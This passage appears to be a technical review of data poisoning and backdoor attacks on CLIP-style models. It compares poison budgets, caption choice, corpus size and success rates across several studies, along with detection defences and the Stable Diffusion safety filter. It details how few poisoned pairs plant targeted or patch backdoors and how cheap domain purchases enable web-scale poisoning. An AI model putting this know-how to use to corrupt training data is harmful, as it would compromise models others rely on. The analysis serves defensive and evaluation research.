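The backdoor's success depended more on the number of poisoned images. With 200 patched images (0.02% of the pairs), the undefended model gave the target label, "mushroom", to 54.33% of patched test images. With 500 (0.05%), it did so for all of them. These results can look contradictory because the paper's abstract mentions only the 100% figure and its introduction only the 54.3%.

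The 54% result helps explain why Bansal and colleagues succeeded with 75 patched images when Carlini and Terzis needed 300 for a 50% success rate. Yang, Mirzasoleiman and Gao used the AdamW optimizer, like Bansal and colleagues, but took their captions from the web, like Carlini and Terzis. Their result is much closer to Carlini and Terzis's, so the optimizer alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The captions still could, and so could the amount of training. Their model took about 125,000 training steps, compared with 88,000 for Carlini and Terzis and 1.5 million for Bansal and colleagues. But this is a single result, and another run might have turned out differently.

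Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, also report a 93.75% success rate for the targeted attack on an undefended model trained on a million CC3M pairs, but this may not be independent confirmation. All 20 figures in their table for that model's ordinary accuracy match those in the SafeCLIP paper, which is unlikely for two separately trained models. Zhang and colleagues probably reused the earlier accuracy figures, and perhaps the attack success rate too. They also give the poison rate as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another.

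### Why testing a defence takes so much poison

Even the smaller SafeCLIP budget, 100 pairs in a million, is 100 times the poison rate that Carlini and Terzis used for a single image. A weaker attack would make it hard to tell whether a defence works. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time, it fools an undefended model on about 6 of 16 images. If a defence reduced that to 2, a gap at least this large would still appear about 22% of the time by Fisher's exact test even if the defence did nothing. With 500 pairs per image, SafeCLIP reduced the number from 15 to 1, which would happen by chance about once in a million trials.

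Researchers also want a defence to withstand a stronger attacker than they expect. In the first version of their paper, Yang, Mirzasoleiman and Gao assumed that the attacker could poison up to 0.05% of the dataset, or 500 pairs in a million. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, they kept that limit for targeted poisoning and set a limit of 0.15%, or 1,500 pairs in a million, for backdoors. These limits describe the strongest attacker the defence was designed for, so they don't show how much poison an attack needs.

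### The same 35 pairs with better captions

Yao and colleagues kept the poison count fixed and changed the captions. They picked 24 images at random, gave each a random ImageNet class as its target label, and added 35 poisoned pairs per image to a million pairs from CC3M or YFCC. They then trained a ResNet-50 for 10 epochs. Their baseline was the attack from *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, with ordinary captions that mention the target label.

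| Captions | Successes on CC3M | Successes on YFCC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 16 of 24 (66.67%) |
| Chosen and rewritten to fit the target class | 23 of 24 (95.83%) | 22 of 24 (91.67%) |

With 24 images, each success changes the rate by about four percentage points, so the decimals mean little. The improvement is still too large to be luck. If captions made no difference, a gap as large as the one on CC3M would appear about 1% of the time, and one as large as that on YFCC about 7%. For the two corpora together, the probability is below one in a thousand, assuming the outcomes are independent.

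Ordinary captions are often mostly about something other than the target label. For example, one baseline caption for "refrigerator" is "casual young girl leaning on an opened refrigerator", which pulls the poisoned image partly towards texts about girls. The ToxicTextCLIP caption for the same label describes a refrigerator in a kitchen with dish cabinets on both sides. On Yao and colleagues' similarity scale, the baseline caption scores 75 against the class as a whole and the ToxicTextCLIP caption scores 88.

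ToxicTextCLIP first ranks existing captions by how well the rest of the text fits the class, then generates new ones from the best. The selection and the rewriting each help. With only one of the two, the attack succeeded on 20 or 21 of the 24 images in CC3M. (The text and the table disagree about which variant got 20 and which 21, but a difference of one image hardly matters.)

Variety among the captions also seems to matter. When Yao and colleagues generated captions with an ordinary search procedure, many were nearly identical, and the attack succeeded on 18 images. It succeeded on 23 when they used a procedure that favours variety and a filter that removes near-duplicates. This fits the 2021 argument for varied captions, although the difference of five images could be due to chance.

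Part of the gain may come from the captions' resemblance to the victim's prompts. Yao and colleagues measure how well a caption fits a class by comparing it with the average embedding of standard descriptions such as "a photo of a refrigerator", and a zero-shot classifier uses the same kind of average. They don't compare their captions' performance with that of the plain descriptions, so we can't tell how much the more natural wording adds.

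Better captions may reduce the number of poisoned pairs needed by up to about two thirds. The attack on SafeCLIP's undefended model needed at most 100 ordinary captions per image to succeed on 15 of 16 images, while ToxicTextCLIP reached about the same rate with 35. The comparison is rough because the SafeCLIP model trained for more than three times as many epochs.

Better captions also help backdoors. When Yao and colleagues combined the patch attack of Carlini and Terzis with their own captions, a result the attacker wanted came first in 85.73% of searches, up from 79.27%. They don't give the poison count for this test. In another experiment, they put the trigger in the text instead of the image, so that a search containing the made-up word "zx" would return pictures of boats. They used 20 boat pictures with five captions each, or 100 pairs in a million. On CC3M, a boat came first in 72.13%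 of searches when the poisoned pairs had random captions and 92.66% when they had chosen ones.

### 0.0035% or 0.084%

The ToxicTextCLIP attack has two defensible poison rates. One image has 35 poisoned pairs, and all 24 together have 840:

$$\frac{35}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.0035\%,\qquad \frac{24\times 35}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.084\%$$

The 0.0035% figure is the poisoning rate for changing the label of one image, and 0.084% is the malicious share of the whole corpus. The 2021 figure of 0.0001% is also a rate per image, so the fair comparison is with 0.0035%, which is 35 times as high. Comparing it with 0.084% would wrongly suggest that the later attack needs 840 times as much poison per image.

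| Experiment | Target images | Pairs per image | Rate per image | All poisoned pairs | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicTextCLIP | 24 | 35 | 0.0035% | 840 | 0.084% |
| SafeCLIP, smaller budget | 16 | 100 | 0.01% | 1,600 | 0.16% |
| SafeCLIP, larger budget | 16 | 500 | 0.05% | 8,000 | 0.8% |

Researchers don't always say whether a poison rate covers all the poison or only the pairs for one target image. The SafeCLIP ceiling of 0.05% "of the dataset size" makes sense only as a limit per image, because the larger attack in the same paper uses a total of 0.8%, 16 times the ceiling. According to the same paper, RoCLIP fails at poison rates above 0.0015%, which is 15 pairs in a million. If the RoCLIP tests also had 16 target images, this must be a rate per image too, because 15 pairs would be too few to give each image one. The caption of a SafeCLIP plot gives a starting poison rate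 of 0.08%, which matches neither of the main targeted attacks under either definition.

The rate per image is also the better guide to how many poisoned pairs the attack needs, as long as the pairs for one image don't help with another. Neither study tested this by training a model with only one target image, so a single image might need somewhat more than 35 pairs.

### Half the attacks succeed by the second epoch

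Yao and colleagues also varied the number of captions per image. On both CC3M and YFCC, attack success rose with the number of captions and levelled off at about 35. This plateau is not the smallest number of captions that works. At 35 captions, 23 of 24 attacks succeeded on CC3M, which left almost no room for improvement.

The corpus mattered more for text backdoors. On CC3M, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs were enough to put a picture the attacker wanted among the top five or ten results in over 80% of searches. On YFCC, a trigger word took 75 pairs and a trigger sentence took 250. Yao and colleagues suspect that YFCC's noisier captions make all associations harder to learn, including poisoned ones. If so, the number of poisoned pairs needed may differ between corpora of the same size.

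The attacks also worked early in training. On CC3M, targeted poisoning reached a 50% success rate by the second epoch. Yang, Mirzasoleiman and Gao report that at a poison rate of 0.01%, one epoch is enough to poison the model. With 100 poisoned pairs per target image, the model trains on that image 100 times in a single epoch, each time in a different pair.

The early successes look less surprising when counted this way. In the ToxicTextCLIP experiment, 35 pairs over two epochs made 70 appearances. In the 2021 experiment, three pairs over 30 epochs made 90 appearances and succeeded 40% of the time. All three cases had a similar number of appearances, although the 2021 model also saw many more clean pairs in between.

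### A fixed rate in a growing corpus

The caption curve also helps explain why success levelled off when Yao and colleagues enlarged the corpus at a fixed poison rate. If they fixed the rate at 0.0035% per image, a corpus of 200,000 pairs would contain seven poisoned captions for each image, and a corpus of a million would contain 35. Success also levels off near 35 captions when the corpus stays the same size, so the two curves may show the same effect.

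Whether 35 captions would work in 10 million pairs is unknown, but a comparison with 2021 suggests that the amount of clean data matters. In the 2021 attack on the full YFCC subset, the target image appeared 450 times during training, and the attack succeeded 20% of the time. In Yao and colleagues' sample of one million YFCC pairs, each target image appeared only 350 times, yet even ordinary captions succeeded 67% of the time. If only the number of appearances mattered, the 2021 attack should have succeeded at least as often. The extra clean data may have weakened the 2021 attack, but the later attack also had more captions per image, and its victim model was trained with a different optimizer and smaller batches.

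Very small corpora don't seem to be easier to poison, either. Zhang and colleagues trained an undefended model on the 80,000 pairs of COCO and report success on 68.75% of target images, which is 11 of 16 if they used as many targets as SafeCLIP. If their poison rate is per image, each image had 40 poisoned pairs at 0.05% or 400 at 0.5%. Either would be more than in ToxicTextCLIP, whose corpus was over ten times as large. A model trained on so little data may not have learned the target classes well enough for the attacker to move an image into them. The difference between 11 and 15 of 16 could also be chance, since a gap that large would appear about 17% of the time if the true success rates were equal.

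## Reruns of 2025 on CC3M, CC12M and RedCaps

In 2021, the patch backdoor worked half the time when 0.01% of CC3M was poisoned. In 2025, Huang and colleagues planted it again at the same rate, and it worked 100% of the time. They also planted it in CC12M and RedCaps, each about four times as large as CC3M, and in a vision transformer as well as a ResNet-50. They were mainly testing a detector, not looking for the smallest number of poisoned pairs that would work.

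### Reproduced, but with twice the success

In the documentation for their code, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms as *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, they say they reproduced Carlini and Terzis's results except for clean accuracy. They attribute the difference in clean accuracy to dead links, which left them with 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% meant about 230 poisoned images.

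The attack success rate also differed, at 100% instead of 50%, so "reproduced" means only that a backdoor works at a 0.01% poisoning rate. One such result could be luck, but Huang and colleagues also came close to 100% on the other two corpora. If half of all models learned a full backdoor and the rest learned none, the chance of three near-perfect scores in a row would be only one in eight.

Their setup helps to explain why later researchers found the backdoor so much easier to plant. Bansal and colleagues reached 98% with 300 images, but they used small batches and trained for 64 epochs, so either could have been the reason. Huang and colleagues kept the 2021 batch size of 1,024 and the 30 epochs. With fewer pairs, their model took fewer training steps than the 2021 models did:

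$$\frac{2{,}300{,}000\times 30}{1{,}024}\approx 67{,}000\quad\text{compared with}\quad 88{,}000$$

So a near-perfect backdoor needs neither small batches nor longer training. One known difference from 2021 is that the reruns used AdamW instead of momentum SGD. The SafeCLIP result suggests that the optimizer is probably not the whole explanation, and caption wording and patch details could still matter.

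### The same rate in 12 million pairs

The table shows the patch results. The counts for CC12M and RedCaps assume complete datasets of 12.4 million pairs (Changpinyo et al.) and 12.0 million pairs (Desai et al.), respectively. The real counts may be somewhat lower because of dead links.

| Network | Corpus | Captions | Poison rate | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
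| ResNet-50 | CC3M | false | 0.01% | about 230 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | CC12M | false | 0.01% | about 1,240 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | RedCaps | false | 0.01% | about 1,200 | 96.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | CC3M | false | 0.1% | about 2,300 | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | CC3M | truthful | 0.07% | about 1,600 | 95.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | CC3M | truthful | 0.07% | about 1,600 | 19.0% |

The backdoor also works in larger corpora when the poisoning rate is held constant. Carlini and Terzis had planted backdoors only in CC3M and smaller samples of it. But at a constant rate, a larger corpus contains more poisoned images, about five times as many in CC12M as in the 2.3 million pairs, so success could depend on either the rate or the number of poisoned images. Huang and colleagues didn't try putting the same 230 images into CC12M, which would have been a better test of which one matters.

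The slightly lower success on RedCaps might come from its captions. Reddit users wrote them for each other, and some hardly describe the picture. Desai and colleagues give the example of a Shiba dog captioned "mlem!". Yao and colleagues suspected that noisy captions make all associations harder to learn, including false ones.

CC12M is some evidence against this, though. When Changpinyo and colleagues had annotators rate 100 of its captions, only 76.6% fitted their images well, compared with 90.3% in CC3M. The backdoor still reached 100% on CC12M. The three-point gap could also be due to chance in training.

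### A vision transformer with ten times as much poison

Huang and colleagues report the patch backdoor on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate for the ResNet-50. They chose this rate after a coarse search for the lowest one that worked reliably. The result suggests that the transformer is harder to backdoor, but it doesn't show that the transformer needs ten times as much poison. The ResNet-50 already reached 100% at 0.01%, so its minimum may be lower, and the transformer's may be well below 0.1% because the search was coarse.

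The truthful-caption results compare the two networks more fairly because both had the same poison rate. The backdoor worked on 95.0% of patched images with the ResNet-50 and on 19.0% with ViT-B/16. Even 19% is far above chance, so the transformer learned something about the patch. The gap is too large to come from the choice of test images, but a second training run of each network might narrow or widen it.

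In the 2021 experiments, larger networks were easier to backdoor than smaller ones, at least up to about 30 million parameters. In the 2025 reruns, ViT-B/16 was harder to backdoor than the ResNet-50, even though its image encoder alone has roughly 86 million parameters. The type of network seems to matter as well as its size.

The tiles might be the reason, as they might be for ViT-B/32. In ViT-B/16 they measure 16 × 16 pixels, the same size as the trigger patch. If the patch lines up with the grid, it fills one tile, but at most positions it is split across two or four tiles, each containing a different part of it. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which makes it easier to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. The transformer has to learn more of this ability from examples. Huang and colleagues' code records the trigger's position in each poisoned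 image, which suggests that the position varied.

The gap may also be due to the amount of training data. Vision transformers generally need more data than convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy, and 2.3 million pairs is little for a network of this size. A transformer that has learned less about ordinary images may also learn less about a patch that appears on one image in a thousand. If so, the gap could shrink or disappear in a corpus of hundreds of millions of pairs. To test this, researchers would have to train both networks on corpora of different sizes, poisoned at the same rates, starting at 0.01%.

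Of the triggers tested on the ResNet-50, the plain patch has the lowest reported poisoning rate. The coarse search gave rates of 0.07% to 0.1% for the others.

### What truthful captions cost the attacker

When the captions are truthful, the patched pictures show bananas. The model can use the banana to match each picture to its caption, so learning the patch helps less.

On the ResNet-50, the attack with truthful captions used seven times as many images as the one with false captions and still succeeded slightly less often. The difference between the minimum numbers of images the two attacks need could be larger, since nobody has found either minimum. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, 75 images with false captions had a higher success rate (95%) than 1,500 with truthful ones (84%).

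In 2021, Carlini and Terzis compared false captions at 0.01% in CLIP with truthful labels at 1% in earlier attacks, a hundredfold gap. With truthful captions, the CLIP rate in these reruns is 0.07%, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 14. The gap disappears when measured by the number of poisoned pictures, since Saha and colleagues used about 650 at 0.5%, or about 1,300 at 1%, compared with about 1,600 here. The CLIP attack succeeded far more often, so this doesn't prove that the two methods are equally hard to poison. But much of the apparent hundredfold advantage came from false captions and a large corpus, rather than from anything special about CLIP's training.

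The exact number of poisoned images is slightly uncertain. The model cards that Huang and colleagues published with the two truthful-caption models give a poison rate of 0.1%, or 2,300 images, rather than 0.07%, or about 1,600. The corpus may have had only about 1,600 captions containing the word "banana", which would have limited the rate to 0.07% even if the researchers had set it to 0.1%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the networks, because both cards give the same rate.

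A shortage of suitable pictures would also limit a real attack of this kind. An attacker who uses false captions can use any image, but one who uses truthful captions needs hundreds or thousands of genuine pictures of the target. If the target is a rare object, the corpus may not contain enough pictures to alter, so the attacker would have to add new ones.

### One target image, poisoned 230 times

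Huang and colleagues' targeted poisoning at 0.01% succeeded in every setting, but each test used only one target image. Even if three such results counted as independent attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate would run from 44% to 100%. In the 2.3 million pairs, the image had about 230 false captions, more than twice the number that was enough for 15 of 16 images in the SafeCLIP study. The result therefore confirms that targeted poisoning works, but does not test the 0.0001% budget.

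### 798 birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector, which looks for images with few close neighbours, on CC3M without adding any poison. The images it flagged included 798 nearly identical pictures of birthday cakes, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". They make up about 0.03% of the downloaded pairs, three times the poisoning rate at which the patch backdoor worked.

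Nobody seems to have planted these images, and their caption is true, but the researchers suspected that the repetition had accidentally created a backdoor. To test this, they used the cake images to reverse-engineer a trigger. A program adjusted the pixels of a pattern until the model matched images carrying it to the cake caption. The researchers then added the pattern to the ImageNet validation images and included the cake caption as a class alongside the usual 1,000.

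*Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, reports that their own CC3M model gave the cake caption to 92.38% of the images. A public ResNet-50 from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and publishes CLIP models, did so for 98.92%. The paper's project page gives 98.8% for the public model.

High success alone is weak evidence that the cakes created a backdoor, because a program can often find such patterns in models that nobody poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found at least one in each of 56 ordinary models. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels redirected 93.82% of the ImageNet validation images to a single wrong class. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made faint patterns that push images towards a chosen text in CLIP models that they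 had not poisoned.

The better evidence is the comparison with control patterns, which reached only 45.37% and 13.09%. Redirecting images to the cake caption was clearly easier. But unlike the cake pattern, the controls started from random pixels and targeted a generic class description instead of a specific caption from the training data. Either difference could have made them weaker, since a pattern built from real pictures may start with an advantage, and a long, unusual caption may be easier to single out than a short description that resembles many others.

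OpenCLIP trained the public model on CC12M, not CC3M. Changpinyo and colleagues mention that some images appear in both corpora, so the model's training data may well include some of the cakes, but how many is unknown. Their captions may also be different. CC3M's builders replaced digits in the captions and deleted mentions of time, which might be how hundreds of cakes with different numbers ended up with the same text, while CC12M's builders left those details in.

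If the model was trained on few of the cake images, or if their captions varied, its 98.92% would be evidence against the idea that 798 repetitions caused the effect. A direct test would be to train two models on CC3M, one with the cake images and one without, and search for a trigger for the same caption in both. If the search worked only in the model trained with them, the repetition would be the likely cause.

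For now, "natural backdoor" is a reasonable name for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but it is unproven that the weakness came from the 798 images. The case also doesn't show how many poisoned pairs an attack needs, because Huang and colleagues searched for a working pattern after the model was trained, whereas someone who plants a backdoor has to choose the trigger before training.

### Poisoned images have few neighbours

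The detector relies on poison being a small share of the corpus. It takes a random batch of training images, embeds them with the model trained on them, and measures each image's distance to its nearest neighbours. An ordinary street scene usually has other street scenes nearby. The patch moves a poisoned image to a region with few other images from the batch, which makes it an outlier.

The low poison rates that make these attacks practical also make them easier to detect. At a rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 images contains 0.1 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch. If there were many, they would lie close together and become one another's neighbours, which would make them look normal. The released code compares each image with its 16 nearest neighbours by default, and the poison rate would have to be about 1.6% for a batch of 1,024 to contain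 16 poisoned images on average.

Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest outlier scores and trained a new model on the rest. The success rates of the patch backdoor and the targeted attack both fell to 0%. In the set of 2.3 million pairs, this discards about 230,000 pairs to remove 230 poisoned ones. Some of the discarded pairs were useless anyway, because the detector also flags pairs whose original image has disappeared from the web and been replaced by a placeholder. The main drawback is the extra computing, since the defender has to train one model to find the poison and another on the filtered data.

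A filter can stop a backdoor without finding every poisoned image. If it missed a tenth of the 230, the remaining 23 would be fewer than any number that has worked for a patch in CC3M. A filter would have to catch a larger share of the pairs in a targeted attack. Three pairs were enough for 40% success in 2021, so it would have to catch almost 99% of the 230 to reduce the attack to that level. The 0% result for the targeted attack is encouraging, but it again comes from one image. An attacker who knows about the filter might also choose a trigger that keeps poisoned images closer to ordinary ones.

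In the same test, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP failed to stop the targeted attack. RoCLIP's failure was expected, because the SafeCLIP study had reported that RoCLIP fails at poisoning rates above 0.0015%, and the rate here was 0.01%. SafeCLIP's failure is more surprising. In its own evaluation, with 500 poisoned pairs per image, it cut successful attacks from 15 of 16 images to 1. At that rate, an attack on a random image would succeed about 6% of the time. With only one image tested here, the failure could be bad luck, or SafeCLIP could work less well in this setup.

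SafeCLIP can also hold back much more data than the filter removes. Zhang and colleagues report that at a poison rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP classifies more than 70% of the clean pairs as potentially harmful and doesn't use them to match images with captions.

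## One thousand images per target in LAION-400M

The pretraining runs described so far used at most 15 million pairs, while OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million. Only one published experiment appears to have poisoned a CLIP-style model during pretraining at that scale. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Terzis and seven colleagues trained a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images for each of 20 target pictures. Ten of the targets were meant to get a wrong ImageNet label, and six did. The other ten were harmless pictures meant to set off a filter for sexual images, and nine did.

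### The attacker can swap pictures but not write captions

LAION-400M is a list of captions and image links. Anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures, and whoever controls a web address at that moment decides which picture it returns. The captions stay as they were when LAION's builders collected them. The attacker in this experiment can therefore replace pictures but can't write captions or add or remove pairs, whereas the attacker in the 2021 experiment could add any pair.

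The team got around this by using captions that already named the target label. For "apple", for example, they collected 1,000 pairs with that word in the caption and replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture. The result looks much like the poison set of 2021, with one picture attached to many different captions about the same thing. They made the swaps only in their local copy, so nobody else's data changed. Buying expired domains that host at least 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost under $60 a year, not the $10 that Huang and colleagues quote.

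Having to use existing captions probably weakens the attack. A search for "apple" also finds captions about phones and computers, and a caption that mentions the fruit may be mostly about something else. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary captions worked much less well than ones chosen to fit the target label. But LAION's captions had all passed a similarity check against their original pictures, so they should describe something visible more often than unfiltered web text does.

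The requirement also restricts the choice of label. The team used only classes whose names appeared in at least 1,000 captions linked to cheap domains, whereas Carlini and Terzis had drawn their labels at random in 2021. The 60% success rate therefore applies to labels that are common on the web, and a rare label might not have enough captions for the attack.

LAION's builders applied their similarity filter to the original pictures, so the swapped ones never went through it. The experiment doesn't measure how many would pass if the person training the model filtered the pairs again after downloading them.

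### Twenty targets in one training run

The team trained a single OpenCLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder for 32 epochs on 16 A100 GPUs, with a batch size of 3,072. They used this run for all 20 targets because retraining CLIP is expensive.

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which introduced RoCLIP, gives 3,200 GPU-hours as the compute needed to train 32 models on CC3M. At the same compute per pair, one model on LAION-400M would take roughly 14,000 GPU-hours, and 32 models roughly 450,000. Newer GPUs and a different network would change these figures, but repeating the run 32 times was clearly infeasible.

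The success rates are therefore shares of target pictures in one model. The 95% Wilson interval is 60% to 98% for nine successes out of ten and 31% to 83% for six out of ten.

For the ten harmless pictures, the team took captions from pairs that LAION's metadata marks as unsafe. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, an existing CLIP model assigned these tags, and fewer than 1% of the images were marked as "not safe for work". Nobody checked the captions by hand, so some of the 1,000 captions for each picture may not have mentioned anything sexual. The paper's main text gives the success rate as "above 90%", but its appendix says 90%. With ten pictures, the only rate above 90% is 100%, so the appendix is right if the attack succeeded for nine.

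### Crossing a threshold or beating 999 other labels

The filter comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion and blocks generated pictures that it classes as sexual. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how it decides. The filter embeds the picture with CLIP and compares the result with 17 stored text embeddings, each for a different sexual concept and with its own similarity threshold. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the filter blacks out the picture. Similarity to any of three further concepts lowers all 17 thresholds.

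A zero-shot classifier makes a different comparison. If *x* is the target picture's embedding, *t* the embedding of the target label, *t*ⱼ those of the other 999 labels, *u*ᵢ the 17 concepts and θᵢ their thresholds, the two attacks succeed when

$$\langle x,t\rangle>\max_{j}\,\langle x,t_j\rangle\qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle x,u_i\rangle>\theta_i\ \text{ for at least one } i$$

The attacker has to make a picture of a dog more similar to "apple" than to any breed of dog on the list to get it labelled an apple. Getting it blocked only requires raising its similarity to one of 17 related concepts above a fixed value, even if the picture is still closer to "dog".

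Some harmless pictures exceed a threshold without any poisoning. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked eight, though none were explicit. When they replaced Trump in the prompt with other people, including Joe Biden and "a man", the filter blocked none. An attacker who starts with a picture near the threshold doesn't have to move it far.

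A similarity threshold isn't always easier to pass than zero-shot classification, though. Rando and colleagues also found that pictures with many unrelated details often escape the filter, because their embeddings lie far from any single concept. A zero-shot classifier would still label such a picture, and the target label could be the closest match even with a fairly low similarity.

The results don't show which attack is easier. If both had the same true success rate, a gap at least as large as six versus nine successes out of ten would appear about 30% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. All ten harmless pictures were also moved towards the same group of concepts, so their outcomes may be less independent than those of pictures with ten different labels.

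It is also unclear what filter the team tested. Stable Diffusion's stored embeddings come from OpenAI's CLIP model and are meaningless in a model that someone else has trained from scratch. The team presumably embedded the 17 concepts again with their own model's text encoder, which was possible because Rando and colleagues had recovered the exact wording of 15 concepts and found close matches for the other two. But similarities may be higher or lower in a new model, and the team doesn't report what thresholds they used or how many of the ten pictures a clean model would have blocked. If the old thresholds were too low for the new model, some of the nine successes could be ordinary false alarms. The attack did not affect the filter that Stable Diffusion's users had, because OpenAI had trained its model on other data.

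### 0.00025% per picture and 0.005% in total

The poison rate for one target is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{400{,}000{,}000}=0.00025\%$$

The paper's main text correctly gives the rate as 0.00025%, but its appendix has 0.000025%, which would mean 100 images per target instead of 1,000. Using Schuhmann and colleagues' count of 413 million unique pairs, rather than 400 million, changes the correct rate only slightly, to 0.00024%.

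The main text can mislead in another way. It says that the attack succeeded 60% of the time "when we poison 1,000 images", which reads as if the training set contained 1,000 poisoned images altogether. The appendix makes clear that each of the ten labels had its own 1,000, and so did each of the ten harmless pictures. In total, the training set contained

$$\frac{20\times 1{,}000}{400{,}000{,}000}=0.005\%$$

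The rate per picture is the one to compare with the 0.0001% of 2021.

| | CC3M, 2021 | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3 million | 400 million |
| Poisoned pairs per picture | 3 | 1,000 |
| Poison rate per picture | 0.0001% | 0.00025% |
| Appearances of the picture in training | 90 | 32,000 |
| Batches containing the picture | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 130 |
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
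| Zero-shot attack success | 40% | 60% |

The LAION attack used 2.5 times the poison rate but 333 times as many poisoned pairs. The two attacks look almost equally easy if only their rates are compared, but the larger corpus looks far harder to poison if only the number of pairs is reported.

### What the two rules would have predicted

If only the number of poisoned pairs matters, three pairs should also succeed 40% of the time in LAION-400M, and 1,000 should hardly ever fail. In the SafeCLIP study, 100 pairs per picture were enough for 15 of 16 pictures in a corpus of one million. The LAION-400M result, six of ten, is lower than would be expected. But if the true success rates in the two studies were the same, the LAION-400M result would still fall this far short about 5% of the time, and its less suitable captions could explain some of the difference.

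If only the poisoning rate matters, LAION-400M needs 400 poisoned pairs for 40% success. The experiment's 1,000 pairs are the same rate as 7.5 in 3 million, so they should do somewhat better than 40%. The observed 60% fits this prediction, but the prediction is loose and the interval around 60% is wide. Even if the true success rate were 40%, six or more of the ten attacks would succeed about 17% of the time.

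So the result favors the rate rule only slightly, mainly because 1,000 pairs is more than either rule requires for 40% success, and both therefore predict that the attack will often work. Using 30 pairs per picture would have separated the rules much better. Under the count rule, 30 pairs should work at least as well as three did in CC3M, but under the rate rule they should almost always fail, because 30 pairs in 400 million are as sparse as a quarter of a pair in 3 million.

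With almost no extra work, the team could have tested smaller numbers in the same training run by giving some of the ten pictures 10, 30, 100 or 300 pairs instead of 1,000. Each success rate would have been very imprecise with so few pictures, but even a rough curve would have shown whether the minimum is closer to three or to 400. No one has tried any number other than 1,000 pairs per picture in this corpus.

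### Comparing budgets across corpora

Including the experiments on smaller corpora doesn't resolve the question either. The table lists targeted attacks on undefended models. All of them use zero-shot classification, and all use ordinary captions, except perhaps the two from 2021.

| Study | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs per picture | Rate per picture | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, CC3M sample | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 15 of 24 |
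| SafeCLIP study, CC3M sample | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 15 of 16 |
| Carlini and Terzis, CC3M | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis, YFCC subset | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, LAION-400M | 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 6 of 10 |

Our estimate of how much more poison a larger corpus needs depends on which experiment we compare LAION-400M with. Yao and colleagues' ordinary captions succeeded 62.5% of the time, nearly the same rate as in LAION-400M. LAION-400M is 400 times the size of their corpus but had 29 times as many poisoned pairs, so the poisoned share was a fourteenth of theirs. This comparison suggests that a larger corpus needs more poison, but not in proportion to its size.

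Using the 2021 result on CC3M as the baseline leads to a different conclusion. The corpus became 133 times larger and the number of poisoned pairs 333 times larger, but success rose only from 40% to 60%. This is about what the rate rule predicts, and it would even be compatible with the required number of pairs growing slightly faster than the corpus.

The two comparisons can't both be right about the effect of corpus size alone. Carlini and Terzis's results on CC3M already conflict on this point with those of Yao and colleagues, whose later attack used nearly 12 times as many pairs in a third of the data but succeeded only somewhat more often. Differences in captions and training length evidently matter enough to hide the effect of corpus size, and the LAION experiment also used a different network and larger batches.

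Batch size may matter independently. The LAION run used batches three times as large and 2.5 times the poisoning rate, so the target picture appeared in a batch 7.5 times as often as in 2021. Evidence from language models is mixed on whether more poison per batch helps an attacker. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included examples teaching them to reply in German to someone called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones worked and 400 did not. When the researchers kept the 500 and added clean data, the effect weakened as the average number of poisoned examples per batch fell below one. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the density of poison in a batch and the share of batches containing any made little difference.

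Neither result carries over directly to CLIP. Targeted poisoning worked in 2021 even though the picture appeared in only one batch in a thousand, so an attack doesn't always need a poisoned pair in every batch. Memorising a single picture may be easier than learning when to switch languages.

### No patch backdoor at this scale

The team tested only attacks on single pictures, so it is unknown how many poisoned pairs would plant a patch backdoor in a model trained on 400 million pairs. We can't just multiply the number used in LAION by 100, the ratio between the two attacks in CC3M, because the team didn't look for the smallest number that works for a picture, and the ratio may change with the size of the corpus.

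The cost of training probably explains this gap too. Including a single patch in the LAION run would have added little to that cost, but it would have shown only whether that one backdoor worked in that one model.

### Later studies stay with smaller corpora or finished models

No later study through the end of 2026 appears to have poisoned a CLIP-style model during pretraining on 100 million or more pairs. Huang and colleagues used up to about 12 million pairs. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* used corpora of 3 million and 6 million pairs.

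Other researchers start from a pretrained model instead. *Perturb and Recover* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors, does so because it takes less computing power than training a poisoned model from scratch. *Beyond Native Success* (2026), which examines how CLIP backdoors behave across different uses, also builds all its poisoned models from OpenAI's weights. Like the results from CleanCLIP's fine-tuned model, these results don't show how much poisoned data an attacker would need if the model were pretrained on 400 million pairs.

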